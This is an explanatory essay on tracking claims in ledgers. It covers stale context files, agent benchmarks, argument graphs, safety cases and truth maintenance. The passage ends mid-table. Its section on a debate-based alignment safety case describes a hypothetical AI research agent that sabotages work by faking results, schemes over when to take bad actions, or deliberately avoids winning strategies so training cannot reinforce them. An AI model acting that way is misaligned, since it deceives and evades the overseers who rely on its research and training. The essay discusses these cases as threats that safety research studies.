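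In theory, β depends on how quickly the thing being measured returns to its usual level. Suppose a patient's potassium is unusually low today, and a fraction e^(−κt) of the difference from normal remains after time t. Today's reading helps a doctor estimate the later level only because some of the difference remains. This benefit, measured as the reduction in squared error, shrinks in proportion to the square of the remaining fraction, or e^(−2κt), so β should equal 2κ. A blood type doesn't change, so its β is zero.

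The researchers tried a range of rates and kept the one that best retrieved the right records. In data from 100 hospital patients, the best rate was 0 for diagnoses, 0.001 for vital signs and prescriptions, and 0.05 for laboratory results. It seems odd that vital signs, such as heart rate, would lose validity 50 times more slowly than laboratory results, and elsewhere the paper suggests a rate of about 5.0 for vital signs. A rate chosen this way reflects how much a record's age helps retrieval, which may have little to do with how soon the record stops being true.

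The validity score was also poor at identifying wrong answers. On 897 news questions, its AUROC was 0.479, compared with 0.5 for guessing and 0.556 for the language model's own confidence. It flagged 24.6% of confident but wrong answers and 29.4% of all answers, so it was slightly less likely to flag these errors than an answer in general. The test may have been unfavourable to the score, because every passage had been chosen in advance for its relevance.

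In a ledger that labels claims only as fresh or stale, decay is another way to choose a date. Validity falls below a threshold γ when the age of the evidence reaches

t = ln(q/γ) / β

For a laboratory result with q at 1, β at 0.05 per day and a threshold of 0.5, this is about 14 days. Setting a date this way for each type of fact makes sense for things that drift, such as prices and blood chemistry. It doesn't suit C1, because a new release either changes default encryption or leaves it alone, and Syed and colleagues acknowledge that their formula can't represent sudden changes.

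### How often written claims go out of date

Many software projects already give AI agents a set of claims to rely on, usually without expiry conditions. Developers write context files, such as CLAUDE.md and AGENTS.md, that tell a coding agent how the project is organised. The agent reads them at the start of every session and generally treats them as true.

Ghimire and Damian (2026), in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, checked these files in 3,346 open-source projects, using a language model with human review at each step. They examined 41,090 claims about where files and folders are, and 184 rules about which parts of the code may use which others. About 5% of the location claims pointed to something the researchers couldn't find. After checking samples by hand, they estimated that 2.2% were real errors, compared with 3.5% in the README files that the same projects write for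 people. When moved code made a location claim stale, developers fixed the claim in 61% of cases, mostly in the same commit as the move.

An error rate of 2.2% is low for a single claim, but projects averaged about 12 location claims each. If errors were spread at random, about 24% of projects would have at least one. Errors probably cluster in neglected projects, which would lower that share. Ghimire and Damian cite an earlier study by Treude and Baltes that found outdated names of code elements in the context files of 23% of the 356 projects it examined.

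The rules about dependencies were much less accurate. Of the 184 rules, 33 (18%) were already broken, usually by older code, on the day someone wrote them, and nearly all of those stayed broken. No expiry condition would have caught them, because they were never true. Many described the structure a team wanted, so a ledger would have to record them as goals, or check them against the code before accepting them as claims.

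Location claims may also make the problem look smaller than it is. A missing folder often causes an error that somebody notices, but a changed value inside a file may cause no error, as in the Cook County case.

### Whether agents notice that a claim is stale

*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI systems notice when later information undermines something they were told earlier. In one scenario, a user mentions cycling to work every day and later reports a broken leg, but never says they have stopped cycling. Each scenario is hidden in a conversation history of up to 150,000 tokens and comes with three questions. The best score on this benchmark, which Wang cites, is 55.2%.

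The best model was Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and its accuracy depended heavily on how the question was put:

| Type of question | New information about the same fact | New information about a related fact |
|---|---|---|
| Asks directly whether the old fact still holds | 92% | 69% |
| Assumes that the old fact still holds | 30% | 14% |
| Makes an ordinary request that depends on it | 71% | 55% |

Gemini could usually identify an outdated fact when asked, but it usually accepted the fact when a user assumed it was still true. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 15.7% overall. Both models date from early 2026, and newer ones may do better. A few scenarios are also debatable. One requires the system to conclude that a user no longer lives in Portland because they found a bark scorpion in their boot during dry heat, when it might be wiser to ask.

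Adding a memory system helped little unless it resolved conflicts as new information came in. The best existing system, LightMem, retrieved the new information for 77.5% of the questions that assumed the old fact, but still got 99% of those cases wrong. Chao and colleagues built a prototype, CUPMem, that compares each new statement with stored ones and marks old entries as current, stale, replaced or unknown. CUPMem raised the accuracy of GPT-4o mini from 8.7% to 68.0%. But it scored only 32% and 43% on ordinary requests, below Gemini without a memory system, so marking a fact as stale did not ensure that the model acted on the change.

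In those tests, the new information was somewhere in the conversation or the system's memory. In *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, Nakayashiki (2026) studied agents that had to decide what to look up. Each agent inherited six short memories with links to their source records and could check only two. One memory recorded that a targeted discount had lost customers and must not be used again. A later record withdrew that ban, and the agent would have found it by checking the memory's source. A competitor then cut its prices, which made the discount tempting.

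The six models in the main run (Claude Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5, and three versions of GPT-5.6) checked the source of the ban in 20.1% of 900 episodes. When Nakayashiki removed the ban from the memory and left the rest, they checked that source in 66.9% of episodes. The experiment doesn't establish why, but the models seem to have treated the ban as settled.

In 150 of these episodes, the ban was out of date and the agents chose their own checks. They followed the old ban in 116 (77.3%). All 32 agents that read the new record made decisions that matched it, as did two of the 118 that did not read it. When Nakayashiki used one of the two checks to show the agents the right record, the number of matching decisions rose from 34 to 145 out of 150. With ten more models, the same change raised the number from 92 to 247 out of 250.

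Showing dates to the agents did not measurably help. Nakayashiki added the date of the latest source record to every memory, and the share of agents that checked the ban fell by four percentage points, which could be chance. Three of the six memories had newer records, so the agents couldn't tell from the dates alone which one mattered.

Agents did far better with a one-sentence instruction to prefer memories that state a limit on one of the actions they were considering. In a version with three such memories, decisions that matched the current record rose from 16 of 150 to all 150. However, the stale ban in this test concerned the most tempting action, so the most relevant memory was also the outdated one. The instruction might do less well when the outdated memory is not the most relevant. The scenario is also artificial, so it shows what can happen once a constraint is stale but not how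 often constraints become stale.

### Needless checks and silent staleness

A strict expiry condition sends people to recheck claims that are still true, while a loose one leaves false claims in use. For a single claim, the choice depends on the cost of each error. Let p be the chance that the claim has become false once a trigger fires, c the cost of a recheck and L the loss from relying on a false claim. A recheck is worthwhile when

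pL > c

In the codebases that Hsu and colleagues built, when a file changed, about 17 of the 88 claims it put in doubt needed attention, so p was about 19%. Rechecking all 88 would be worthwhile if a false claim were ten times as bad as having to do a check, but not if it were only four times as bad. Attaching a trigger to each individual entry would avoid most of the false alarms and make rechecking worthwhile in both cases.

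This calculation treats each claim separately and assumes a reviewer always has time for one more check. A reviewer who can make only 20 checks, chosen at random from the 88 flagged claims, will find about four of the 17 that matter. The other 13 will stay in use, so needless checks can cause silent staleness. The order of the checks therefore matters as much as the number of flags, and reviewers should start with the claims that could change a pending decision.

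The pipeline replay suggests that improving the list of dependencies is better than reacting to every change. Adding imported code to the list reduced stale reuse from 3.3% to 0.4% of commits and increased the share of stages rerun by 1.8 percentage points. Rerunning everything after an undeclared change also reduced stale reuse to 0.4%, but increased the share of stages rerun by 38 percentage points.

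C1's expiry condition needs similar changes. Its current wording would trigger a needless check when version 5 comes out and would miss an edit to the vendor's page. A better version might look like this:

| Trigger for C1 (invented) | Response |
|---|---|
| The digest of the vendor's page for version 4.1 changes | Read the page again and compare it with the stored passage |
| The vendor releases another 4.x version | Run the encryption test on that version |
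| The vendor states what "stored data" covers | Reword C1 if necessary and reassess E1 and E2 |
| Someone publishes a security advisory about storage in Library X | Withdraw C1 until someone has read the advisory |
| 180 days pass since the last check | Review all the evidence and the list of triggers |

The last trigger, the 180-day review, is still necessary because the others cover only what somebody thought to list. If the result of the version 4.2 test depended on the tester's operating system and nobody recorded that, an operating system update would set off none of the first four triggers. The review would be the only scheduled chance to notice.

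## Argument graphs with claims, assumptions, warrants and evidence as nodes

C1's entry uses the vendor's documentation for version 4.1 of Library X as evidence about all of version 4. The entry marks this step as an inference but, even with better expiry triggers, includes no reason to accept it. An argument graph makes that reason a separate node, so people can support it, dispute it or notice that nothing supports it.

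### Toulmin's scheme

Formal logic divides an argument into premises and a conclusion. In *The Uses of Argument* (1958), the philosopher Stephen Toulmin divided it into six parts. His best-known example, which ICAR's *Layout of Argument (Toulmin)* sets out as a single passage, concludes that a man called Harry is presumably a British subject because he was born in Bermuda. Here are the six parts for Harry and for Library X:

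| Part | Harry | Library X (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Harry is a British subject | C1: "Library X version 4 encrypts stored data by default" |
| Data: the facts offered | Harry was born in Bermuda | E1: the documentation for version 4.1 describes this default |
| Warrant: why the facts count | People born in Bermuda are generally British subjects | The vendor describes its defaults correctly and keeps them the same throughout a major version |
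| Backing: support for the warrant | Nationality law | None on file |
| Qualifier: how strong the step is | "Presumably" | "Probably" |
| Rebuttal: when the warrant would not apply | Both his parents were foreigners | A later 4.x release handles some files differently, as E2 (the test of version 4.2) suggests |

As Spinuzzi notes in a blog post on the book, people usually state their data and leave their warrants implied. Writing down the warrant for C1 shows that it has two parts: the vendor describes its defaults correctly, and those defaults stay the same throughout version 4. The first part may well be true, but the ledger contains no evidence for the second. The test of version 4.2 casts doubt on the second part without implying that the page about version 4.1 is wrong.

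The scheme also applies to its own parts. If someone doubts that Harry was born in Bermuda, that statement becomes a claim, with his birth certificate as data. Repeating this step produces a graph.

### What a graph adds to a table

The ledger already shows that C2, "The product built on Library X meets the storage requirement", depends on C1. Drawing the argument for C2 shows that it depends on other things too:

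| Node (invented) | Content | Link |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | Library X version 4 encrypts stored data by default | Supports C2 |
| A1, assumption | The product leaves the default switched on | Supports C2 |
| A2, assumption | The product stores data only through Library X | Supports C2 |
| W2, warrant | The requirement asks only for the kind of encryption that C1 describes | Connects C1, A1 and A2 to C2 |

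If an engineer switched off encryption to make the product faster, C2 would be false even if C1 were true. More evidence about Library X would never reveal this. The graph shows A1 with nothing beneath it, so a reviewer can see that someone needs to check the product's settings.

A graph also lets several claims share a warrant. If 40 claims in a report rely on the same vendor's documentation, they can all link to one warrant node, whereas a table would have to repeat the warrant 40 times or, more likely, would omit it. Someone who finds that the vendor made an error can challenge that node once and list every claim that relies on it. An algorithm can then work out which of those claims still stand.

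### Claims-Arguments-Evidence

Safety engineers have used similar structures for decades in assurance cases, which argue from evidence that a system has some required property. An assurance case about safety is called a safety case. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, sketch one for the claim that an AI model does not add unacceptably to the risk of cyberattacks. They use a notation called Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE), which has three basic kinds of node:

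- A **claim** is a statement about the world. Claims near the top are broad, such as that the model can't help attackers. Those at the bottom are specific enough to test, such as that it scored no higher than a cybersecurity apprentice on a set of tasks.
- An **argument** sits between a claim and its support, and explains why the support is enough.
- **Evidence** may be a test result, a proof, a survey of experts or anything else that bears directly on a claim.

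There are three types of argument node. Decomposition breaks a claim into parts, substitution replaces it with a claim that is easier to test, and evidence incorporation connects it to evidence. Decomposition and substitution usually need a **side-claim**, which states why the step is legitimate. For example, if an argument replaces the claim that a model is bad at real attacks with the claim that it scores poorly on a set of tasks, the side-claim is that the tasks resemble real attacks. A decomposition needs no side-claim when the parts logically imply the original claim.

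An engineer could split C1 into one claim for each 4.x release, with a side-claim that the list of releases is complete. The argument would then no longer need the doubtful warrant that defaults stay the same.

### Goal Structuring Notation

The other common notation, Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), is the most widely used graphical one, according to Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Judges*. It has six main kinds of node:

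| GSN node | Role | Example for C1 (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A claim | C1 |
| Strategy | The reasoning that leads from lower goals to a higher one | Argue separately for each 4.x release |
| Solution | Evidence | A test log for one release |
| Context | Information needed to interpret another node | The list of releases and the definition of "stored data" |
| Assumption | A premise that the argument takes for granted | The tests used the default settings |
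| Justification | Why a strategy or goal is appropriate | Defaults can change between releases |

Black-headed arrows show what supports a goal, and white-headed arrows attach context. A hollow diamond marks a goal or strategy that the author hasn't finished developing.

Goemans and colleagues chose CAE because it is easier for newcomers to read. GSN has an advantage for a ledger because it gives assumptions their own kind of node. In CAE, an assumption can look like any other side-claim until someone notices that it has no evidence.

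### How defeaters attach

Both notations can also record reasons for doubt, called defeaters in CAE. CAE users add each defeater as a node linked to the part of the argument it casts doubt on. An extension of GSN lets users challenge one node with another and mark a challenged part as defeated.

A **rebutting** defeater is a reason to think the claim is false, while an **undercutting** defeater is a reason to think the evidence doesn't support it. The test of version 4.2 rebuts C1. Discovering that the vendor had copied its version 4.1 page from the version 3 manual would undercut E1 without showing that any data was unencrypted.

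Rebuttals and undercutters affect a claim's status differently. If all the evidence on a claim supports it, a successful rebuttal changes its status to "both" among Belnap's four values, while an undercutter that removes its only support changes it to "neither".

A defeater can also be hypothetical. The graph can hold "The tester may have changed the settings" beside E2 until someone checks the settings. This defeater would not belong in a contradiction register because it does not conflict with any evidence on file.

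### Micropublications

Scientific papers made claims without enough evidence long before AI reports did. In *Micropublications*, Clark, Ciccarese and Goble (2014) cite an analysis of more than 300 papers on a neuromuscular disorder, which found that reviews in reputable journals presented statements as facts when there was ultimately no evidence for them. Clark et al. proposed a graph format, based on Toulmin's scheme, that would let a reader trace a claim through cited papers to the original data.

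A micropublication can be as small as a statement and its source. A full one also includes the data, methods, interpretations and citations behind the statement, along with any challenges to it. The statement is written in ordinary language, and translating it into a formal language is optional.

Clark and colleagues contrast this with nanopublications, which record a formal statement and its origin. A nanopublication's "Support" section contains details for filtering, such as the species studied, but no evidence. This is adequate for a settled fact such as "mosquitoes transmit malaria". In the late nineteenth century, when the question was still open, a scientist would have needed the evidence to judge the statement. Most claims that need a ledger are closer to open questions than to settled facts.

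The format was meant to spread gradually, since authors could start with the smallest version. But Clark and colleagues acknowledge that earlier attempts to get authors to write structured abstracts had faltered, because authors are rewarded for publishing claims and have little incentive to formalise them. A language model could reduce this work by drafting the structure.

### Compliance-by-Construction graphs

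Moghaddam (2026), in *Compliance-by-Construction Argument Graphs*, proposes a system in which a language model drafts an argument graph and an ordinary program decides whether to accept it. The design is for high-stakes decisions, such as whether someone qualifies for a public benefit. It has six types of node:

- **Claim:** a proposition that needs justifying, such as that an applicant meets a criterion.
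- **Rule:** a legal or policy requirement that constrains the claims.
- **Evidence:** an excerpt from an admissible source.
- **Assumption:** a premise that the available evidence does not fully support.
- **Inference or strategy:** the reasoning that links lower claims to a higher one.
- **Uncertainty:** a qualification or known gap, attached to a claim.

The system organises the people, events and relationships in a case into a graph. It uses that graph and the rules to retrieve passages that may be relevant. The language model then drafts a fragment of the argument in a fixed format and cites the identifier of at least one retrieved passage for each claim.

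A program called the validation kernel then makes five checks. The last column shows how C1 could pass each of them despite the evidence against it:

| Check | Requirement | How C1 could pass (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence completeness | Every claim links to evidence, or carries the label "assumption" and needs human approval | C1 links to E1, which covers only version 4.1 |
| Evidence admissibility | All evidence comes from approved kinds of source | The list of approved sources includes vendor documentation |
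| Rule coverage | The graph contains every subclaim and step that the rules require | The rules don't require a test of each release |
| Local non-contradiction | No claims in the graph conflict directly, unless the graph records the conflict | The retrieval step missed E2 |
| Provenance completeness | Every AI-written node records the model and prompt versions, the retrieved passages and any human edits | The record contains all of these |

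If the graph passes, the system stores it with its provenance. If it fails, the system lists the violations and starts a repair loop, in which it may retrieve more evidence, ask the model for a new draft or have a person correct the old one.

These checks can establish that a graph has the right form, that its links exist and that an auditor can find out where each part came from, but not that a warrant is true. None of the five tests whether a linked passage supports its claim. Moghaddam's statement that unsupported claims cannot enter the record therefore holds only if "supported" means "linked to an admissible passage". Evaluations of research agents have found many relevant citations that don't support the sentences citing them, and such links would pass the checks.

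The repair loop could even encourage them. A model told that its claim has no evidence can satisfy the check by attaching the most similar passage it has. Another model could check whether the passage entails the claim, but that model could be wrong, and the kernel's decisions would no longer be fully deterministic.

Taken literally, the first check would reject a claim that rests only on other claims, as C2 does, unless someone labelled it an assumption. The fourth check requires conflicts to appear as rebuttals or attacks, but none of the six node types is a defeater. Moghaddam leaves a fuller treatment of conflicting claims to future work.

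Moghaddam's paper supports the design with guarantees that follow from its rules and with illustrative examples, but doesn't report an experiment. It would be useful to plant claims with relevant but insufficient evidence and measure how many pass the checks. Checking form automatically still seems worthwhile, because it would leave reviewers more time to examine the warrants.

### The debate safety case

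*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) presents a much larger graph. In its hypothetical scenario, an AI company uses an agent to do AI research in an offline datacentre. The agent might sabotage the research, for example by faking results. To prevent this, the company trains the agent through debates in which two AI systems argue over an answer and a judge decides who wins.

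The top claim is that the agent is honest enough not to cause unacceptable outcomes. Four key claims support it:

1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game well.
2. An agent that plays well gives correct answers in all but a small share of cases.
3. Continued training keeps the error rate low after deployment.
4. The agent can't cause unacceptable outcomes at that error rate.

Here is one branch below the second claim, in simplified wording:

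| Node | Content |
|---|---|
| C2.2 | An agent that plays the game well makes few mistakes |
| C3.5 | For most questions, a debate that explored every argument and counterargument would reach the truth |
| C4.5 | The simulated human judges in that debate are accurate enough |
| C5.1 | The human judgements they imitate have limited systematic error |
| E6.1 | Results from trial debates, checked against known answers where possible |
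| D6.1 | Defeater: nobody knows how low the systematic error has to be |
| D6.2 | Defeater: good judgement in mathematics may not carry over to questions without checkable answers |
| D6.3 | Defeater: people may have biases that nobody has identified |

The exhaustive debate in C3.5 would take far too many resources to run, so the safety argument includes a separate claim that the trained agent gives nearly the same answers as that debate would. The argument therefore depends, several steps down, on how well people judge debates.

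An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose sabotage takes at least five bad actions and the agent takes 1,000 actions before the datacentre resets. If each action independently has a 0.1% chance of being bad, the chance of five or more bad actions is about 0.4%. If biased judges let the chance per action rise to 0.5%, the chance of five or more is about 56%. A scheming agent would not choose its bad actions independently, so a real safety case would need a stronger argument than this calculation.

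The graph also shows gaps in the argument. One claim is that the main threat to successful training is an agent that deliberately avoids winning strategies so that training doesn't reinforce them. Buhl and colleagues call this mostly a hunch and leave its evidence box blank. They also leave a blank under the claim that small changes in the debate's inputs won't change its outcome. They conclude that the argument isn't strong with current techniques. Anyone who disagrees can point to the nodes that should change.

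AI developers have shown some interest in such arguments. Buhl and colleagues reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind had committed to producing safety cases for future systems that cross certain capability thresholds, and that Anthropic and OpenAI had committed to similar documents. These commitments can change, and they don't show that any released model came with a complete safety case. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought that a safety case covering all the risks of a frontier model was not yet feasible.

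### Language models as reviewers

Because assurance cases are slow to review, several groups have tested whether language models can help. Yu and colleagues had four models review four published cases against four criteria. They used three kinds of prompt and ran each combination five times, which produced 960 reviews. One of the researchers then rated each review from 1 (best) to 5 (worst).

The models were most useful for checking form. With step-by-step instructions, DeepSeek-R1, the best of the four, scored 1.55 for usefulness on form (lower is better) and between 2.70 and 3.15 on the other three criteria. In the safety case for an infusion pump, it correctly flagged that the goal "'Overinfusion' is mitigated" had no support.

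However, that safety case used the label G3 for two goals. Only one of them lacked support, but Gemini 2.0 Flash reported that both did. All four models sometimes missed duplicate labels. An ordinary program can find every duplicate, so there is little reason to use a language model for this.

The models also disagreed about the quality of the cases, with Fleiss' kappa ranging from −0.16 to 0.15, where 0 is roughly chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones would probably do better.

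Experts don't agree much about defeaters either. *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner, 2026) analysed two experts' ratings of whether each of 171 AI-written defeaters specified what was wrong, where and why. The defeaters concerned a car's adaptive cruise control and the system that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider.

Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from −0.02 to 0.44. The formula is

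κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the share of cases on which the raters agree and p_e is the share expected by chance. On "why" for the cruise control, they agreed on 42 of 75 defeaters, or 56%. Because both gave the top rating to most defeaters, they would have agreed on about 57% by chance, so kappa was slightly negative. This doesn't mean that the experts' views were opposed, but their ratings give little guidance on which defeaters are good.

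Rohlinger and colleagues trained a program to rate defeaters, and it reached an average F1 score of 0.84. It learned from cases where the experts agreed, so it may be less helpful with disputed ones. A defeater can also get a high rating for being specific and plausible even if the problem it describes doesn't exist. The ratings could help people decide which defeaters to investigate first, but someone would still have to investigate them.

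*Evaluating Assurance Cases as Text-Attributed Graphs for Structure and Provenance Analysis* (Ikhwantri and Marijan, 2026) tested whether models could predict which nodes in an assurance case should be linked. The best model, which used both the text and the structure of the graph, had an AUC of 0.855, so it would rank a randomly chosen real link above a false one about 86% of the time. Without the graph component, its AUC fell to 0.677. Three small language models that saw only the text scored between 0.51 and 0.59. The test used only 11 human-written cases, but a tool like this might be good enough to suggest missing links for a person to check.

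The same model scored only 0.667 after training on cases written by GPT-4o, which suggests that those cases have a different structure. Ikhwantri and Marijan also conclude, on weaker evidence, that GPT-4o reproduces the content of human cases better than their structure. They paired each human-written node with a generated one and counted 75% to 99% of the human nodes as recovered, but their definition sets no minimum similarity for a pair. Average text similarity was only 0.04 to 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1, so many of the pairs may have had little in common.

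### False rigour, confirmation bias and cost

One objection to argument graphs is that they make weak arguments look rigorous. The debate safety case requires all four of its key claims to be true. If each had a 90% chance of being true and they were independent, the chance that all four were true would be only about 66%, which a graph of four boxes doesn't show. Adding numbers could make the argument look even more rigorous than it is. Goemans and colleagues avoid a numerical risk threshold because it would suggest more rigour than current methods can provide.

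They reply that an explicit argument, even an imperfect one, shows people exactly where they disagree. That is a good reason to let readers inspect the graph. Someone who sees only a label such as "validated" doesn't get this benefit, since the label could mean merely that every claim had a link.

A graph can also encourage confirmation bias. An author who starts with "the product meets the storage requirement" and works downwards looks for support at every step. Eliminative argumentation is meant to counter this. Authors list reasons the claim might fail, called defeaters, and become more confident in the claim as they rule them out. But they can still choose defeaters that are easy to rule out. It is more reliable to have someone else add them, preferably someone who does not benefit if the claim is accepted.

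The most practical objection is that argument graphs take a lot of work to write and review. Yu and colleagues cite an air traffic control safety case of more than 500 pages that refers to nearly 400 other documents, and note that large cases can take months to write. Reviewers who have to find the argument in that much material may end up mainly checking how it is presented. A language model can draft nodes quickly, but people still have to check them, so the queue for reviewers could grow.

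A ledger can avoid much of this work by using graphs selectively, as micropublications allow. The year Library X's vendor was founded needs only a statement and a source. A full graph is worthwhile for C2 because someone may rely on it to approve the product, and an engineer could check assumption A1 in only a few minutes.

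## Working out which claims still stand when evidence changes

If the product turns out to have Library X's default encryption switched off, C2 (the product meets the storage requirement) no longer holds, but C1 (Library X encrypts by default) still does. With two claims, anyone can work this out from the graph. But if a vendor retracts a page that supports 40 claims, and other claims depend on those, a person will probably miss some of the affected claims.

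Since the 1970s, computer scientists have written programs that work out which claims still stand when evidence changes, and current claim ledgers mostly reuse their methods. The main methods are tracing the reasons for a claim, settling objections to it and calculating a score for it.

### Tracing reasons with justifications

Jon Doyle's truth maintenance system (1979) records why a program believes each statement. It labels a statement IN if the program currently has a good enough reason to believe it, and OUT otherwise. A statement labeled OUT isn't necessarily false. A justification for a statement lists other statements that must be IN and, optionally, some that must be OUT. A statement that isn't a premise is IN if at least one of its justifications is satisfied.

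The Library X record needs two justifications:

- J1: C1 is IN if E1 (the vendor's page about version 4.1) and W1 are IN. W1 is the warrant that the vendor describes its defaults correctly and keeps them the same throughout version 4.
- J2: C2 is IN if C1, A1 (the default is on), A2 (the product stores data only through Library X) and W2 (the requirement asks only for this kind of encryption) are IN.

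Leave aside the test of version 4.2 for now. Suppose the vendor admits that it copied the page from the version 3 manual, and someone withdraws E1. The program then takes these steps:

1. It labels E1 OUT.
2. It looks up the justifications that list E1 and finds that J1 is no longer satisfied.
3. It looks for another justification for C1. There isn't one, so it labels C1 OUT.
4. It does the same for everything that depends on C1. J2 fails, and C2 has no other justification, so C2 is OUT too.
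5. Nothing depends on C2, so it stops.

If a laboratory had tested every 4.x release and found no unencrypted files, its log (E3) could have given C1 a second justification. The program would have found that justification at step 3 and left both claims IN.

Step 3 can go wrong when support is circular. Suppose someone had cited C2 in support of C1, because the product could hardly meet the requirement if its library left data unencrypted. After E1 is removed, C1 still has a justification that relies on C2, and C2 has one that relies on C1, so a naive program would leave both IN. A correct program first clears the labels of everything downstream of E1, then restores only what it can reach from the remaining premises, so it restores neither C1 nor C2.

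Requiring a statement to be OUT is useful for defaults. If J1 also required E2, the test of version 4.2, to be OUT, C1 would hold until someone accepted the test result and would hold again if they withdrew it. The rule is blunt because a badly run test would remove C1 as completely as a good one.

### Listing the assumptions behind each claim

Temple University's *Problem Solving and Truth Maintenance Systems* explains that a justification-based system works with one set of assumptions at a time, while an assumption-based system can work with several at once, even if they are incompatible. De Kleer's *An Assumption-Based TMS* (1986) introduced the assumption-based design, which labels each claim with the smallest sets of assumptions that would establish it.

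Suppose the laboratory's log is on file, along with A3, the assumption that its list of 4.x releases is complete. The labels would be:

| Claim | Sets of assumptions that establish it (invented) |
|---|---|
| C1 | {E1, W1} or {E3, A3} |
| C2 | {E1, W1, A1, A2, W2} or {E3, A3, A1, A2, W2} |

To withdraw a premise, the program ignores every set that contains it. Without E1, each claim still has one set, so both stand. Without A1, C1 keeps both of its sets but C2 has none, so only C1 stands. A reviewer can also check, without changing the ledger, that both claims would fall if E1 and A3 both failed. The table also shows that A1 is in every set for C2, so checking the product's settings is more useful than collecting a third source about Library X.

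When assumptions contradict each other, the system records the combination as a "nogood" and stops using any set that contains all of them. For example, E1 and W1 imply that version 4.2 encrypts all stored data. E2 and the assumption that temporary files count as stored data imply that it does not. These four assumptions form a nogood. The system can't determine which one is wrong, but a reviewer can compare what follows if the vendor is right with what follows if the tester is right.

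The drawback is that the number of sets can grow very quickly. If a conclusion needs ten claims and each has three alternative sets, the conclusion can have up to 3^10, or 59,049, sets. The summary claim of a long report could easily have this problem.

### Settling objections with attack graphs

In 1995, Phan Minh Dung proposed a method that ignores what arguments contain and considers only which arguments attack which others. Suppose there are three arguments about Library X:

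- a: Version 4 encrypts stored data by default, because the vendor's documentation describes that default.
- b: It does not, because a test of version 4.2 found unencrypted files.
- c: The test shows nothing about the default, because its log records that the tester had changed the settings.

Here b attacks a, and c attacks b. A set of arguments defends an argument if the set attacks every one of its attackers. Let F(S) be all the arguments that a set S defends. The **grounded extension** is the smallest set for which F(S) = S. To find it in a finite graph, start with the empty set and apply F until nothing changes:

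F(∅) = {c}

F({c}) = {a, c}

F({a, c}) = {a, c}

Nothing attacks c, so the first step accepts it. The second step accepts a, because c attacks b, the only attacker of a. The third step adds nothing, so the grounded extension is {a, c}. Researchers call a's return "reinstatement". Before anyone found the tester's settings, the grounded extension was {b}, and a, the argument for C1, had failed. If someone now shows that the settings in the log came from a different test, this new argument, d, defeats c. The grounded extension becomes {b, d}, and the argument for C1 fails again.

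The graph has no support links, so the argument for C2 has to include the argument for C1. An attack by b on C1's argument is then also an attack on C2's. If nobody records the second attack, C2 will still stand after C1 has been rejected.

Every attack graph has exactly one grounded extension, as *Reasoning by Cases in Structured Argumentation* (2017) notes, so two people who start from the same graph should get the same answer. The grounded extension is also cautious. Suppose two tests of version 4.2 used the same settings and got opposite results. Their arguments attack each other, and each has no defender but itself. *Credulous and Skeptical Argument Games for Complete Semantics* (2014) proves that the grounded extension excludes such arguments, so neither is accepted. A ledger should mark both as undecided rather than defeated, because an argument is defeated only when an accepted argument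 attacks it.

Dung's method doesn't consider how good an argument is. It accepts any argument that nobody has attacked, however thin the evidence, so "the tester may have changed the settings" would defeat b just as a log proving the change would. A ledger that uses attack graphs therefore needs a rule that an attack has no effect until someone has filed evidence for it.

### Numerical strengths and the copied source

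Other methods give each argument a strength between 0 and 1. One of the common ones is DF-QuAD, which *On Gradual Semantics for Assumption-Based Argumentation* (2025) credits to Rago and colleagues. *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (2026) applies it to decisions by language models. Each argument starts with a base score β. The method then combines the strengths of its attackers (a₁, a₂ and so on) and its supporters (s₁, s₂ and so on):

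g = (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)… − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)…

A side with no arguments counts as 1. The final score is

β + (1 − β)g if g is positive, or β + βg if g is negative.

Say that C1 has a base score of 0.5, E1 supports it with a strength of 0.8, and E2 attacks it with a strength of 0.6. Then:

g = (1 − 0.6) − (1 − 0.8) = 0.2

score = 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.60

Now a blogger copies the vendor's page, and someone adds the blog post to the ledger as a second supporter with a strength of 0.8:

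g = 0.4 − (0.2 × 0.2) = 0.36

score = 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.36 = 0.68

The score has risen although nobody has learned anything new about Library X. Copying a weak source can raise a score even more. If the only support for C1 were a forum comment with a strength of 0.3, C1 would score 0.35. With ten copies of the comment, it would score 0.69. Quadratic energy, an alternative formula in the same paper, adds strengths instead of multiplying them. With that formula, the copied vendor page would raise C1 from 0.52 to 0.75.

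The scores can also make a dependent claim look more secure than the claim it depends on. If C2 has a base score of 0.5 and C1 supports it with a strength of 0.60, C2 scores 0.80. Lowering C2's base score to 0 would reduce its score to 0.60, but adding A1 as a second supporter with a strength of 0.5 would raise it back to 0.80, even though A1 is one more thing that could be false. DF-QuAD raises C2's score for each supporter and can't represent that C2 needs all of them.

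Circular support is worse. If C1 and C2 each have a base score of 0.5 and support only each other, the first update raises both scores to 0.75, the second raises them to 0.875, and with further updates they converge to 1. *Change in Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation* (2025) warns that, for numerical methods in general, the scores in some graphs may never settle.

A claim's score also depends heavily on the inputs. *From User Preferences to Base Score Extraction Functions in Gradual Argumentation* (2026) shows that a single attacking argument with a strength near 1 drives a claim's score almost to 0, whatever its base score. Like other single scores, this one hides a dispute when support and attack are equally strong.

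### AutoResearch's support sets

*AutoResearch* (Kumar, Lagun and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of AI agents that automates research from the literature search to the draft paper. When someone corrects the code or data behind a result, the system's Transactional Research Ledger identifies which claims, decisions and sentences in the draft have lost their support.

For each claim c, the ledger stores S(c), a list of sets of evidence, each of which is sufficient if all its members hold. It also stores R(c), evidence that the claim needs whichever set it relies on, and D(c), things that the claim depends on but that don't count as support. The claim is "live" if

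(some set in S(c) has only live members) ∧ (everything in R(c) and D(c) is live)

An evidence record is live if nobody has rejected or superseded it, the run that produced it has not failed or been invalidated, and everything it derives from is live. Here is how C2 might look:

| Part of the entry for C2 (invented) | Content | What happens if it is lost |
|---|---|---|
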